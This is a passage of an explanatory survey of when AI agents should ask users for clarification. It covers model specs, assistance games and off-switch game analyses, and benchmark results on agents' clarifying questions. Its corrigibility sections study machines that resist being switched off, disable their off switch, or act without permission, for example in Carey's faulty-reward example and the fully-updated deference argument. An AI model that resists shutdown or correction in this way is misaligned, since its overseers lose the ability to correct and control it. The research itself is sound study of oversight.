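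Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By his account, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check when the user might regret the request on reflection. Covering all the possibilities works well for a chatbot, which can answer both readings of a question. It can be the worst choice for an agent. If an agent is unsure which of two subscriptions to cancel, cancelling both guarantees that the user loses one they wanted to keep.

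Mowshowitz criticises two of the changes. The new list of risks groups misunderstood goals with execution errors as failures that originate with the model, and he would have kept them separate. His objection has force because the two need different remedies, but a model can follow the advice on clarification however the risks are grouped. He also criticises OpenAI for moving the principle of controlling side effects from the highest level of the Spec, which users can't override, to a level they can override. A user can now tell an agent to be less careful about side effects, which may lead it to ask fewer questions but removes a protection against wrong guesses.

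Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) instead generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out any suitable rule itself, so Claude has to judge the value and cost of a question case by case. Anthropic's account of how it trains agents is more specific and describes rewarding them for pausing in ambiguous situations.

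Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules, in contrast to the constitution, which emphasizes character. The two differ less on when to ask, because the Model Spec's "as appropriate" also leaves the decision to the model's judgment. A model that follows either document still has to estimate how likely it is to have misread the user and how serious a mistake would be.

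## Uncertainty about human preferences as a reason to defer

The value of asking is calculated for a single task. AI safety researchers have applied the same reasoning to the larger question of whether a machine that is unsure what people want would let them overrule it or switch it off.

### A game with one shared goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defined the setting that later papers call an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities after everything the human does, including instructions, corrections and ordinary behaviour. It learns what the human wants without adopting those desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it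 should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

In the paper's example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a machine then makes 90 of either item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a machine that saw this would infer a clear preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04, but the machine infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, even though neither behavior is written into the rules of the game.

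### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question of control to a single decision. A machine is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action does harm. The human knows U and the machine doesn't. The machine has three options:

- It can act without consulting the human, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the machine's beliefs.
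- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the value of acting and the value of switching off, so deferring is never worse than either. It is strictly better than both whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

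Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action when it would do harm. If the machine is certain that U is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring.

The gain from deferring can become very small while the machine is still uncertain. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant might book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average and proposing it first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and proposing it first is worth 40.5.

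The result also requires the human's choice to depend on U. If the human tossed a coin in the first example, deferring would be worth only 1. A machine that treats being switched off as a random event has a reason to prevent it.

### Doubts that the human can't settle

So far the human has known U. Suppose instead that a machine proposes a software update, and neither it nor the user knows whether the update will speed up the user's computer (+10) or crash it (−10). The user, like the machine, has to judge by the average, which is 2, and so approves the update. Deferring is then worth 2, the same as acting.

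More generally, deferring is worth E[max(E[U | what the human knows], 0)]. If the human knows U, this is the earlier formula. If the human has no information that the machine lacks, deferring is worth the same as the better of acting and switching off.

The machine's belief about U is the same in both examples, 60% for +10 and 40% for −10, yet deferring gains 4 in one and nothing in the other. The machine therefore can't decide whether to defer from its belief about U alone, just as an agent couldn't decide from a score of 0.49 whether to ask about the subscription or retry the gym's website. It also needs to know how much of its doubt the human could settle.

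A machine can have good reason to defer even if it knows exactly what the human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a machine could still lack a fact that the human has, and choose an action the human knows to be disastrous. When the machine is instead unsure about the user's preferences, a user who hasn't made up their mind can't immediately settle that doubt.

Often the user and the machine each have information the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows which version its deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

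| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for approval, a user with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and approves. The overall average is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the machine runs the old code without asking and waits for approval only when it has the new code. The best plan therefore has the machine sometimes act without permission, even when the user is perfectly rational.

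The machine wouldn't need to do this if it could tell the user which version the code was for. The user would then approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can share everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without any loss. An agent that asks for approval should therefore report what it has found. Partial measures are less dependable, and the paper gives cases in which informing the human better, giving the machine less information or adding a limited channel between them makes the machine defer less often under the best plan.

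### People make mistakes

A human who knows what they want may still press the wrong button. Let q be the machine's probability that U is +10 rather than −10, and e the chance that the human makes the wrong choice in either case. Acting is worth 10 × (2q − 1) and deferring is worth 10 × (q − e), so deferring is better only when e is less than 1 − q, the chance that acting is a mistake. A machine that is 60% sure U is +10 should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but at 95% it should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

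A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine that is overconfident about what people want will also overrule competent adults.

Mishearing weakens the case for deferring, as human error does. In the second hotel example, deferring gains only 0.5, so a 2% chance of mishearing Alice's yes as a no, or her no as a yes, would make it better to book outright. Neth adds that a machine might not value her answer even if it were sure to hear it correctly. The proof assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. But exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can rationally refuse free information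 because it might be misleading.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a machine that receives a series of orders and learns the human's preferences from them. They prove that if the human sometimes gives bad orders, the best machine outperforms one that always obeys because it sometimes disobeys. In their simulations, a learning machine obeyed less and less until it followed only the orders that served the human's preferences.

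That advantage depends on the machine having a suitable model of the human. When the researchers left out some features the human cared about, the machine obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blind obedience. They conclude that designers should for now err on the side of obedience. One way is to have the machine obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model can account for them. If the model often can't, the machine keeps obeying.

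### Wrong assumptions built into the machine

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch is most needed when the designers have made a mistake, and that the same mistake can remove the machine's reason to obey. In his example, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the harmful outcome at +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even when told to shut down.

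In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and the action is harmful, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. If the designers instead program the machine to shut down whenever it is ordered to, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the faulty machine can find a route that the shutdown order doesn't cover. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to avoid.

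He also finds that the test of the first orders misses a case. A machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one will seem to predict every order perfectly, and may then carry out the bad action every time.

A machine with no programming error can also resist correction if it starts out too sure of the wrong goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot is 80% sure that the person wants one at the side and one on top.

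If the person puts a block at the side, the robot reasons that they were certain to do so under the true goal and had a 50% chance of doing so under the other. Its probability for the true goal rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, which is still below one half, so it puts the last block on top. If the person starts with the top, the true goal is already out of reach. No move by the person leads to the right shape if the robot initially gives the wrong goal a probability above two-thirds.

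The robot can fix this by treating the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted a block on top would have put it there, because that move is unambiguous, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. The robot then builds the right shape whatever it believed at first, unless it was already certain. This assumes that the person chooses moves almost perfectly and can signal each goal with a different move without any disadvantage. Still, the example shows that a machine's readiness to accept correction depends on how it interprets people as well as on how uncertain it is.

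### When the machine has learned all it can

Deferring helps only while the human knows something the machine doesn't. A machine that could learn people's goals by watching them would eventually have no reason to defer. If it foresaw this, it might resist being switched off now so that it could act on what it will learn later. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this argument to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which directed it at Russell's research group in Berkeley.

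In the example where deferring is worth 6, a machine would also get 6 if it disabled its switch, learned U in some other way and acted only if U was positive. If the human made the wrong choice 5% of the time, deferring would be worth only 5.5, so disabling the switch would be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the machine can learn about U only from the human's decision.

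One reply is that a machine that had learned people's goals correctly would do what they wanted anyway, but the machine may not learn the right goals. If the designers' assumptions rule out the true goal, more evidence will make the machine more confident without making it right. The argument is therefore most serious when combined with Carey's. Designers could try to keep the machine permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful.

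The problem is less pressing for everyday agents because each request brings new uncertainty. Even after years of observation, an agent may not know which of two subscriptions a user wants to cancel today. For long-lasting goals, some researchers look for a permanent reason to accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that allow people to update them at any time, though it warns that a machine may do serious damage before anyone requests an update.

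### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does.

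A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because it had to learn both what the human wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward, and most of its early blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero separates the two problems. One part of its network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, another predicts the human's next action, and a search procedure uses both to plan. The table gives results with a simulated human. The imitation-trained assistant learned from recordings of an expert helper.

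| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Imitation-trained | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When AssistanceZero built something wrong and the player broke one or two of the blocks, it often removed the rest.

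This is good evidence that a machine can plan while uncertain which of a vast number of goals is the right one. It is weaker evidence about agents that take instructions in words, because the assistant couldn't read requests or ask questions. Training also relied on comparing each block with the true plan, and no such plan exists for most of what users want. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by having one language model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant completed it.

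*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents without any training. In its system, REVOIR, a language model lists what the user might want and weights each possibility by how well it fits the conversation. The system scores possible actions under each possibility, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking. It therefore keeps explicit estimates of P(i), the probability of each reading, and of how good each action would be under that reading.

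In a household planning test with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often calculated that answering first was as good as asking. Ordinary reasoning agents adapted less well, and generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

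Like the methods that generate clarifications, REVOIR can still miss a reading that its language model doesn't list.

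## An experiment that asks agents for two scores

REVOIR estimates the probability of each reading and simulates the user's answers, which takes many calls to a language model. Matsnev tested a method that takes only one call per step, in which the model writes down its request uncertainty and its action confidence each time it chooses an action. The experiment compared agents that report both scores with agents that report only confidence, to see which were better at choosing when to ask.

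### Three agents

At each step, the two-score agent writes four things in this order:

1. its reasoning about the situation
2. its request uncertainty, from 0 to 1, with an explanation
3. its next action
4. its confidence in that action, from 0 to 1, with an explanation

The prompt requires the agent to ask the user for clarification if its request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, and in the paper's pseudocode the surrounding software enforces this rule. An agent told to "cancel my subscription" would therefore have to consider that the request doesn't name a subscription before settling on the music service. The record keeps both scores and both explanations.

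The two one-score agents come from a method for controlling agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), which had agents report their confidence and an explanation after each action. One version doesn't see its earlier scores, and the other keeps them in its record. In the original method, low confidence made the agent reconsider its action, for example by switching tools or searching more widely, but never led it to ask the user a question. Matsnev left out this reconsideration and gave both agents the option to ask, so neither agent uses a method designed to detect ambiguous requests.

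### Requests with details removed

The experiment used two simulated environments. In WebShop, an agent searches an online shop with more than 1,000 products and buys one that fits the request. In ALFWorld, it carries out household tasks by typing commands. Matsnev made half of the requests in each environment underspecified by removing details. In WebShop, he removed words such as "black" or "leather" and kept only the type of product and the price limit. In ALFWorld, he removed either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere".

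The experiment used five models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. With each model, each agent attempted 100 tasks per environment, once each. The experiment also tested the agents on the original WebShop and ALFWorld tasks and on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated copies of 11 websites, to check whether the extra score interfered with ordinary work.

An agent asks for clarification by taking a single action, without writing a question. If it does this on a stripped task, the software reveals the whole original request, so an agent that wondered about the price would still learn the colour. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent asks, but not what it would ask. Real users answer only the question they are asked, and sometimes they don't answer it.

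Removing words mechanically also doesn't guarantee that those words matter to the user. For *Ambig-DS*, the data-science test in which agents built models for unintended goals, reviewers kept a task only if clarifying it would change a choice that a competent solver must make. Matsnev describes no such check, and recommends that future tests use requests that are ambiguous to begin with and judge how informative the agents' questions are.

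### Precision, recall and F1

The main results use three measures of how well an agent chooses when to ask:

- Precision is the share of the runs with a question in which the request was stripped.
- Recall is the share of the runs with a stripped request in which the agent asked.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 50 of 100 requests are stripped, and an agent asks in 25 runs, 20 of which have a stripped request. Its precision is 20/25 = 0.8 and its recall is 20/50 = 0.4, so its F1 is 0.64/1.2 = 0.53. This is below the ordinary average of 0.6 because F1 is always closer to the lower of the two numbers when they differ.

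The table gives the F1 of each agent. "Memory" means the one-score agent that can see its earlier scores.

| Model | ALFWorld, one score | ALFWorld, memory | ALFWorld, two scores | WebShop, one score | WebShop, memory | WebShop, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.367 | 0.538 | 0.638 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.151 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.722 | 0.116 | 0.176 | 0.614 |
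| GLM-4.7 | 0.087 | 0.383 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.355 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.639 | 0.074 | 0.168 | 0.505 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.722 | 0.165 | 0.220 | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The two-score agent has the highest F1 in nine of the ten comparisons, but its lead with GPT-5.1 on WebShop means very little. There, GPT-5.1 with two scores asked about only 10.5% of the stripped requests, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were about complete requests. The model may have treated "find me a shirt under $50" as leaving the choice open.

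The two-score agent lost only with DeepSeek on ALFWorld, where the simplest agent had a higher F1 score and succeeded in 54.0% of runs, compared with 22.9%. These percentages can't both come from 100 runs. They fit 34 successes in 63 runs and 19 in 83, and the paper doesn't explain the missing runs. Even if all the missing runs were failures, the simplest agent would still lead by 34 successes to 19.

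### Comparison with an agent that always asks

Half of the requests were stripped, so an agent that asked about every request would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The two-score agents score 0.68 on ALFWorld, barely above that, and 0.46 on WebShop, well below it. GLM is the only model that scores above 0.67 on WebShop.

This is a known weakness of F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information gets its best F1 by labelling every case positive. F1 doesn't count the cases where an agent correctly doesn't ask, so an agent can raise its F1 just by asking more often.

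Always asking is not a good policy in practice. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task, and the model's average completion score across different simulated users went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. The average number of steps rose from 28 to 38.

Accuracy, the share of runs in which the agent correctly chose whether to ask, is a fairer measure here because an agent that always asks scores only 0.5. The two-score agents average 0.68 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.58 for the simplest agent and 0.63 for the one with memory. On WebShop the two-score agents average 0.49, which is about chance, while the one-score agents average 0.32 and 0.29.

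An accuracy that far below one half means that the one-score agents asked mostly about the wrong requests. The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to work out how often each agent asked about each kind of request. These are the averages over the five models:

| Agent | ALFWorld, stripped | ALFWorld, complete | WebShop, stripped | WebShop, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 34% | 17% | 14% | 49% |
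| One score with memory | 41% | 15% | 19% | 60% |
| Two scores | 70% | 34% | 48% | 52% |

On ALFWorld, the two-score agents asked questions more often about both stripped and complete requests. They were also more selective, with a gap of 36 percentage points between the two rates, compared with 17 for the simplest agent. GPT-5.1 was the clearest case, asking about 48% of the stripped requests and 3% of the complete ones.

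On WebShop, the second score raised the rate at which agents asked about stripped requests by 34 points and left the rate for complete requests almost unchanged. That is a large improvement, since the agents had been asking more often about complete requests, but it only brings the two rates level. These rates are averages across models that differed widely. GLM asked clarifying questions on 83% of stripped requests and 39% of complete ones, Qwen on 51% of both, and GPT-OSS on 26% of stripped requests and 84% of complete ones.

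The paper doesn't discuss why agents would ask more about complete requests. A request for a black leather item in a particular size may often have no obvious match in the shop, so the agent gets stuck and asks for help, while a request without those details fits the first cheap product it finds. The agent would then be asking because the task is difficult, and a separate score for the request should keep that difficulty from being confused with ambiguity. Even the complete requests may also leave something open, such as the pattern on a black shirt, in which case some of the questions would be sensible even though the experiment counts them as mistakes.

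### Changing the threshold

Matsnev also ran the two-score agents with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75:

| Threshold | Average F1, ALFWorld | Average F1, WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The two lower thresholds probably give similar results because the prompt describes only three points on the scale, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent that gives only those scores will ask in the same cases under either threshold.

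The best threshold depends on the model. Raising it to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's recall on ALFWorld from 48% to 4%. The same change gave DeepSeek the best F1 in the experiment, 0.878, and increased its success rate from 22.9% to 34.8%. A developer would have to tune the threshold for each model, using requests already known to be ambiguous or clear.

DeepSeek's recall on ALFWorld rose from 93% to 98% when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.75, and GLM's recall on WebShop rose from 64% to 83% when it went from 0.25 to 0.5. If the scores had stayed the same, a higher threshold could only have reduced the number of questions. Chance variation between runs may explain some of the increase. But the prompt also includes the threshold, so a model that would ask anyway can give a score high enough to allow it. The score would then partly reflect a decision to ask that the model had already made.

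*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models' stated confidence in their answers changed with the format of the question, and it advises developers not to base decisions on stated confidence alone. Agreement among repeated answers was more informative but more expensive.

### Overconfidence

All three agents were overconfident with every model. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. Asking separately for uncertainty about the request did not correct the overconfidence.

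Some of the gap may arise because action confidence applies to a single step, while the calibration test compares it with the success of the whole run. An agent can open the right product page and still fail by later picking the wrong size. Matsnev used the last score of each run, which reduces the problem because little remains to be done by then.

The scores were still useful for ranking runs. On the original WebShop tasks, GPT-5.1's final confidence was higher for the successful run in 81% to 90% of pairs containing one success and one failure. The two-score agent had the highest percentage.

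Matsnev found that multiplying the scores from all the steps seemed to work even better on ALFWorld mostly because of run length. Failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller result. For the simplest agent with GPT-5.1, the product ranked the successful run higher in 91% of pairs. Replacing the agent's scores with random numbers gave 92%, and using only the number of steps gave 96%.

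### The cost in completed tasks

Averaged over the five sets of tasks and five models, the success rate was 28.6% for the simplest agent, 27.8% for the one with memory and 27.0% for the two-score agent. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution", meaning that solving the task, rating the action and rating the request compete for a limited amount of reasoning. When the two-score agent failed a task that the simplest agent completed, it often wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then only briefly justified its action. According to the paper, the loss is greatest on demanding tasks. GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on REAL and from 31.9% to 26.1% on the original WebShop tasks, but rose slightly on ALFWorld, from 57.5% to 58.9%.

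The results give this explanation little support, though it is plausible. With about 100 tasks per condition and one run per task, chance could easily produce a difference of about a percentage point in the overall average. On REAL, success rates rose with two scores, from 1.9% to 13.0% for DeepSeek and from 0% to 13.0% for GLM, which is the opposite of what we would expect from dilution.

About 1.2 points of the overall 1.6-point fall also come from a single combination, DeepSeek on the ALFWorld tasks with stripped requests, which dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%. Without it, the two-score agents would have done slightly better on average than the agents with memory, although the paper attributes the 0.8-point gap between the two groups directly to the longer prompt.

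DeepSeek's drop may come more from its questions than from divided attention. On the original ALFWorld tasks, where the experiment doesn't score questions, its success rate was almost the same with one score (72.9%) as with two (70.9%). On the modified tasks, the two-score agent asked questions on 66% of the complete requests, and it did better when a higher threshold made it more selective. The paper doesn't report how many questions an agent asked per run, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek wasted its steps on repeated questions.

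Better questions hardly increased the number of completed tasks, even though an agent that asks about a stripped request gets the missing details. On the modified WebShop tasks, the average success rate was 10.0% for the simplest agent and 10.3% for the two-score agent. On the modified ALFWorld tasks, the rates were 41.2% and 37.3%, or 38.0% and 40.9% without DeepSeek. In WebShop, finding the right product seems to have been a bigger obstacle than knowing what the user wanted.

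### Is it the score or the instructions?

Besides the request for a second score, the two-score prompt includes the scale, the test of what a real user would accept, an instruction to "be meticulous" before choosing an action, and a requirement to ask a question if the score is high enough. The one-score agents get a single sentence telling them to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details.

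Any of these differences could have produced the extra questions. No condition gives a one-score agent the same careful instructions, and none asks for request uncertainty without them. Comparing the two one-score agents isolates the effect of memory, but no comparison isolates the effect of the second score. Matsnev writes that the one-score agent with memory and the two-score agent differ only in the second score and its explanation, but they also differ in the instructions that come with that score.

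*Ambig-DS* suggests that instructions alone can have a large effect on when agents ask questions. Its agents didn't report scores, but they could ask one question before starting work, under a prompt that either encouraged or discouraged questions. With the discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question on 94% of the tasks that didn't say which column of data to predict, and on none of the complete versions. No agent in Matsnev's experiment did as well, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The discouraging prompt failed on tasks that left out the scoring measure, where GPT-5.4 never asked a question. The encouraging prompt made agents ask questions on complete tasks as well, often about style or things the prompt already said.

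A test by Li and colleagues comes closest to the missing control. Their system calculates disagreement between readings separately from the uncertainty within each reading. When they replaced this calculation with a prompt that had a model choose directly between acting, asking the user and checking facts, the average success rate fell from 28.2% to 25.8%. An agent with neither the calculation nor the prompt achieved 17.4%, so more than three-quarters of the improvement remained without the calculation. The 2.4-point drop amounts to about four of the 115 retail tasks and less than one of the 50 airline tasks. On a later version of the benchmark, the calculation had a similar advantage, 29.0% to 26.3%.

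Even the simpler version in that test separates the two kinds of doubt, because it offers a different response to each, though it gives neither a score. This suggests that giving an agent distinct responses to choose from may matter more than having it report distinct scores. But the test used calculated scores, so it doesn't show whether this holds for scores that a model states itself.

The experiment also doesn't directly test the argument against a single score, because the confidence score of Matsnev's one-score agents didn't trigger anything. A direct test would give two agents the same instructions about missing preferences. One agent would ask for clarification when its confidence fell below the best available threshold, and the other would ask when its uncertainty about the request rose above its own threshold.

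### Do the two scores measure different things?

If the two scores measure different things, removing the colour from a request should raise request uncertainty and leave action confidence about the same. Making the product harder to find should lower action confidence and leave request uncertainty about the same. The paper doesn't report the average of either score for stripped and complete requests, and the experiment didn't vary difficulty independently. The paper's main results concern the decision to ask, which could improve even if the two scores largely measured the same thing.

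The paper reports how well each score predicts whether a run will succeed. It finds that request uncertainty predicts success much less well than action confidence, and takes this as a sign that request uncertainty is suited to detecting ambiguity and not to predicting failure. But the calculation treats high request uncertainty as a prediction of success, when one would expect it to predict failure. A result below one half therefore means that failed runs had higher request uncertainty, and a result far below one half means that the score predicts failure well.

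Read this way, the results raise some doubt about the separation. On the original WebShop tasks, with nothing removed, request uncertainty at the first step was higher for the failed run in 54% to 77% of pairs, depending on the model. The figure was about 90% for GPT-5.1 on REAL, but with Qwen on REAL, the successful runs had higher request uncertainty.

Two things could explain the link with failure. The agents may have reported more uncertainty about the request because the task looked hard, in which case the second score mixes difficulty with ambiguity, just as a single score does. Or some of the original requests may have been ambiguous, and the agents failed because they guessed wrong. It would help to have people label those requests as clear or ambiguous without knowing which runs failed.

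A more realistic test could also check whether each question was necessary. *iPrefBench* (2026) does this for agents that operate a phone. Some of the missing details can be inferred from the user's history, and others are known only to the user. By default, agents asked for at most 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply, and between 60% and 77% of their questions were necessary. Adding a separate phase for questions raised the success rate but also led to more needless questions. An agent with a useful measure of request uncertainty should be able to succeed more often and ask fewer needless questions, since it would no longer be uncertain about a preference it had already found in the user's history.

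## Separate detectors, training rewards and internal signals

Matsnev's agents make both judgements in a single response, but developers have other ways to separate them. They can have one agent look for missing information and another do the task. They can also train a model to ask questions that reveal the user's goal, or look for signs of ambiguity in the numbers a model computes as it reads. Each method produces a signal that a request is unclear, but the signal helps only if it changes what the agent does next. Models often fail to act on an ambiguity they can recognise.

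### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. The models answered the questions in one test, and in another they judged whether each was ambiguous and listed the interpretations they found. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification |
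|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 recognised three-quarters of the ambiguous questions when it had to judge whether they were ambiguous, but almost never asked for clarification when it had to answer them. The prompt told the models to answer directly, so they might ask more often in an ordinary conversation.

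The third column shows that the models were also poor at recognising ambiguity. With equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, the ten models would classify 51% to 62% correctly. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification on every question it judged ambiguous, it would have done so for about half of the clear ones. Labelling errors in AmbigQA may explain some of these false alarms, and asking a model for interpretations encourages it to find them.

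Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and GPT-4o recognised 62.4% of them as ambiguous, down from 80.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable. An agent that has just read the music service's receipt could similarly assume that "cancel my subscription" refers to that service.

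Newer agents have a similar problem. *HiL Bench* gave models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 a tool for asking a person, and found that they rarely used it at the right time. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics* found that the problem persists in full coding products. Tailored instructions about when to ask raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but that of Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

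Applying a decision rule outside the model may work better than stating it in the prompt. Tang and colleagues tested the rule that a model should answer, ask or decline depending on how many valid answers it has for a question. Writing this rule in the prompt hardly improved the models' choices. Applying it to the number of answers that CircleClar found gave the best results in most combinations of model and dataset. The reference labels again favour CircleClar, but the result suggests that a model can have the necessary information and the right rule but fail to combine them.

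### A second agent that looks for missing information

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divides the work between two agents. A Main Agent explores and edits the code, while an Intent Agent reads the record of that work and looks for information missing from the request. The Intent Agent doesn't have to finish the coding task, so it has less reason to settle for a plausible reading of the request.

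They tested the system on a modified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automated tests check the result. The modified version omits details from the descriptions. An earlier paper, *Ambig-SWE* (2025), made such a version by having GPT-4o shorten them. For example, shortening might remove the name of the faulty function and the expected output, leaving only the fact that some dates display wrongly.

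Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives these shares of problems solved:

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened description, no questions | 54.8% | Not given |
| Shortened description, one agent checks for gaps and codes | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened description, separate detector | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full description | 70.4% | 72.8% |

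With both models, the system with a separate detector solved about eight percentage points more problems than the single agent, or roughly 40 more of the 500. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is also fairer than the one in Matsnev's experiment, because the single agent here had instructions to check for missing information at every turn. However, the second agent uses extra computation, which could account for part of the gain.

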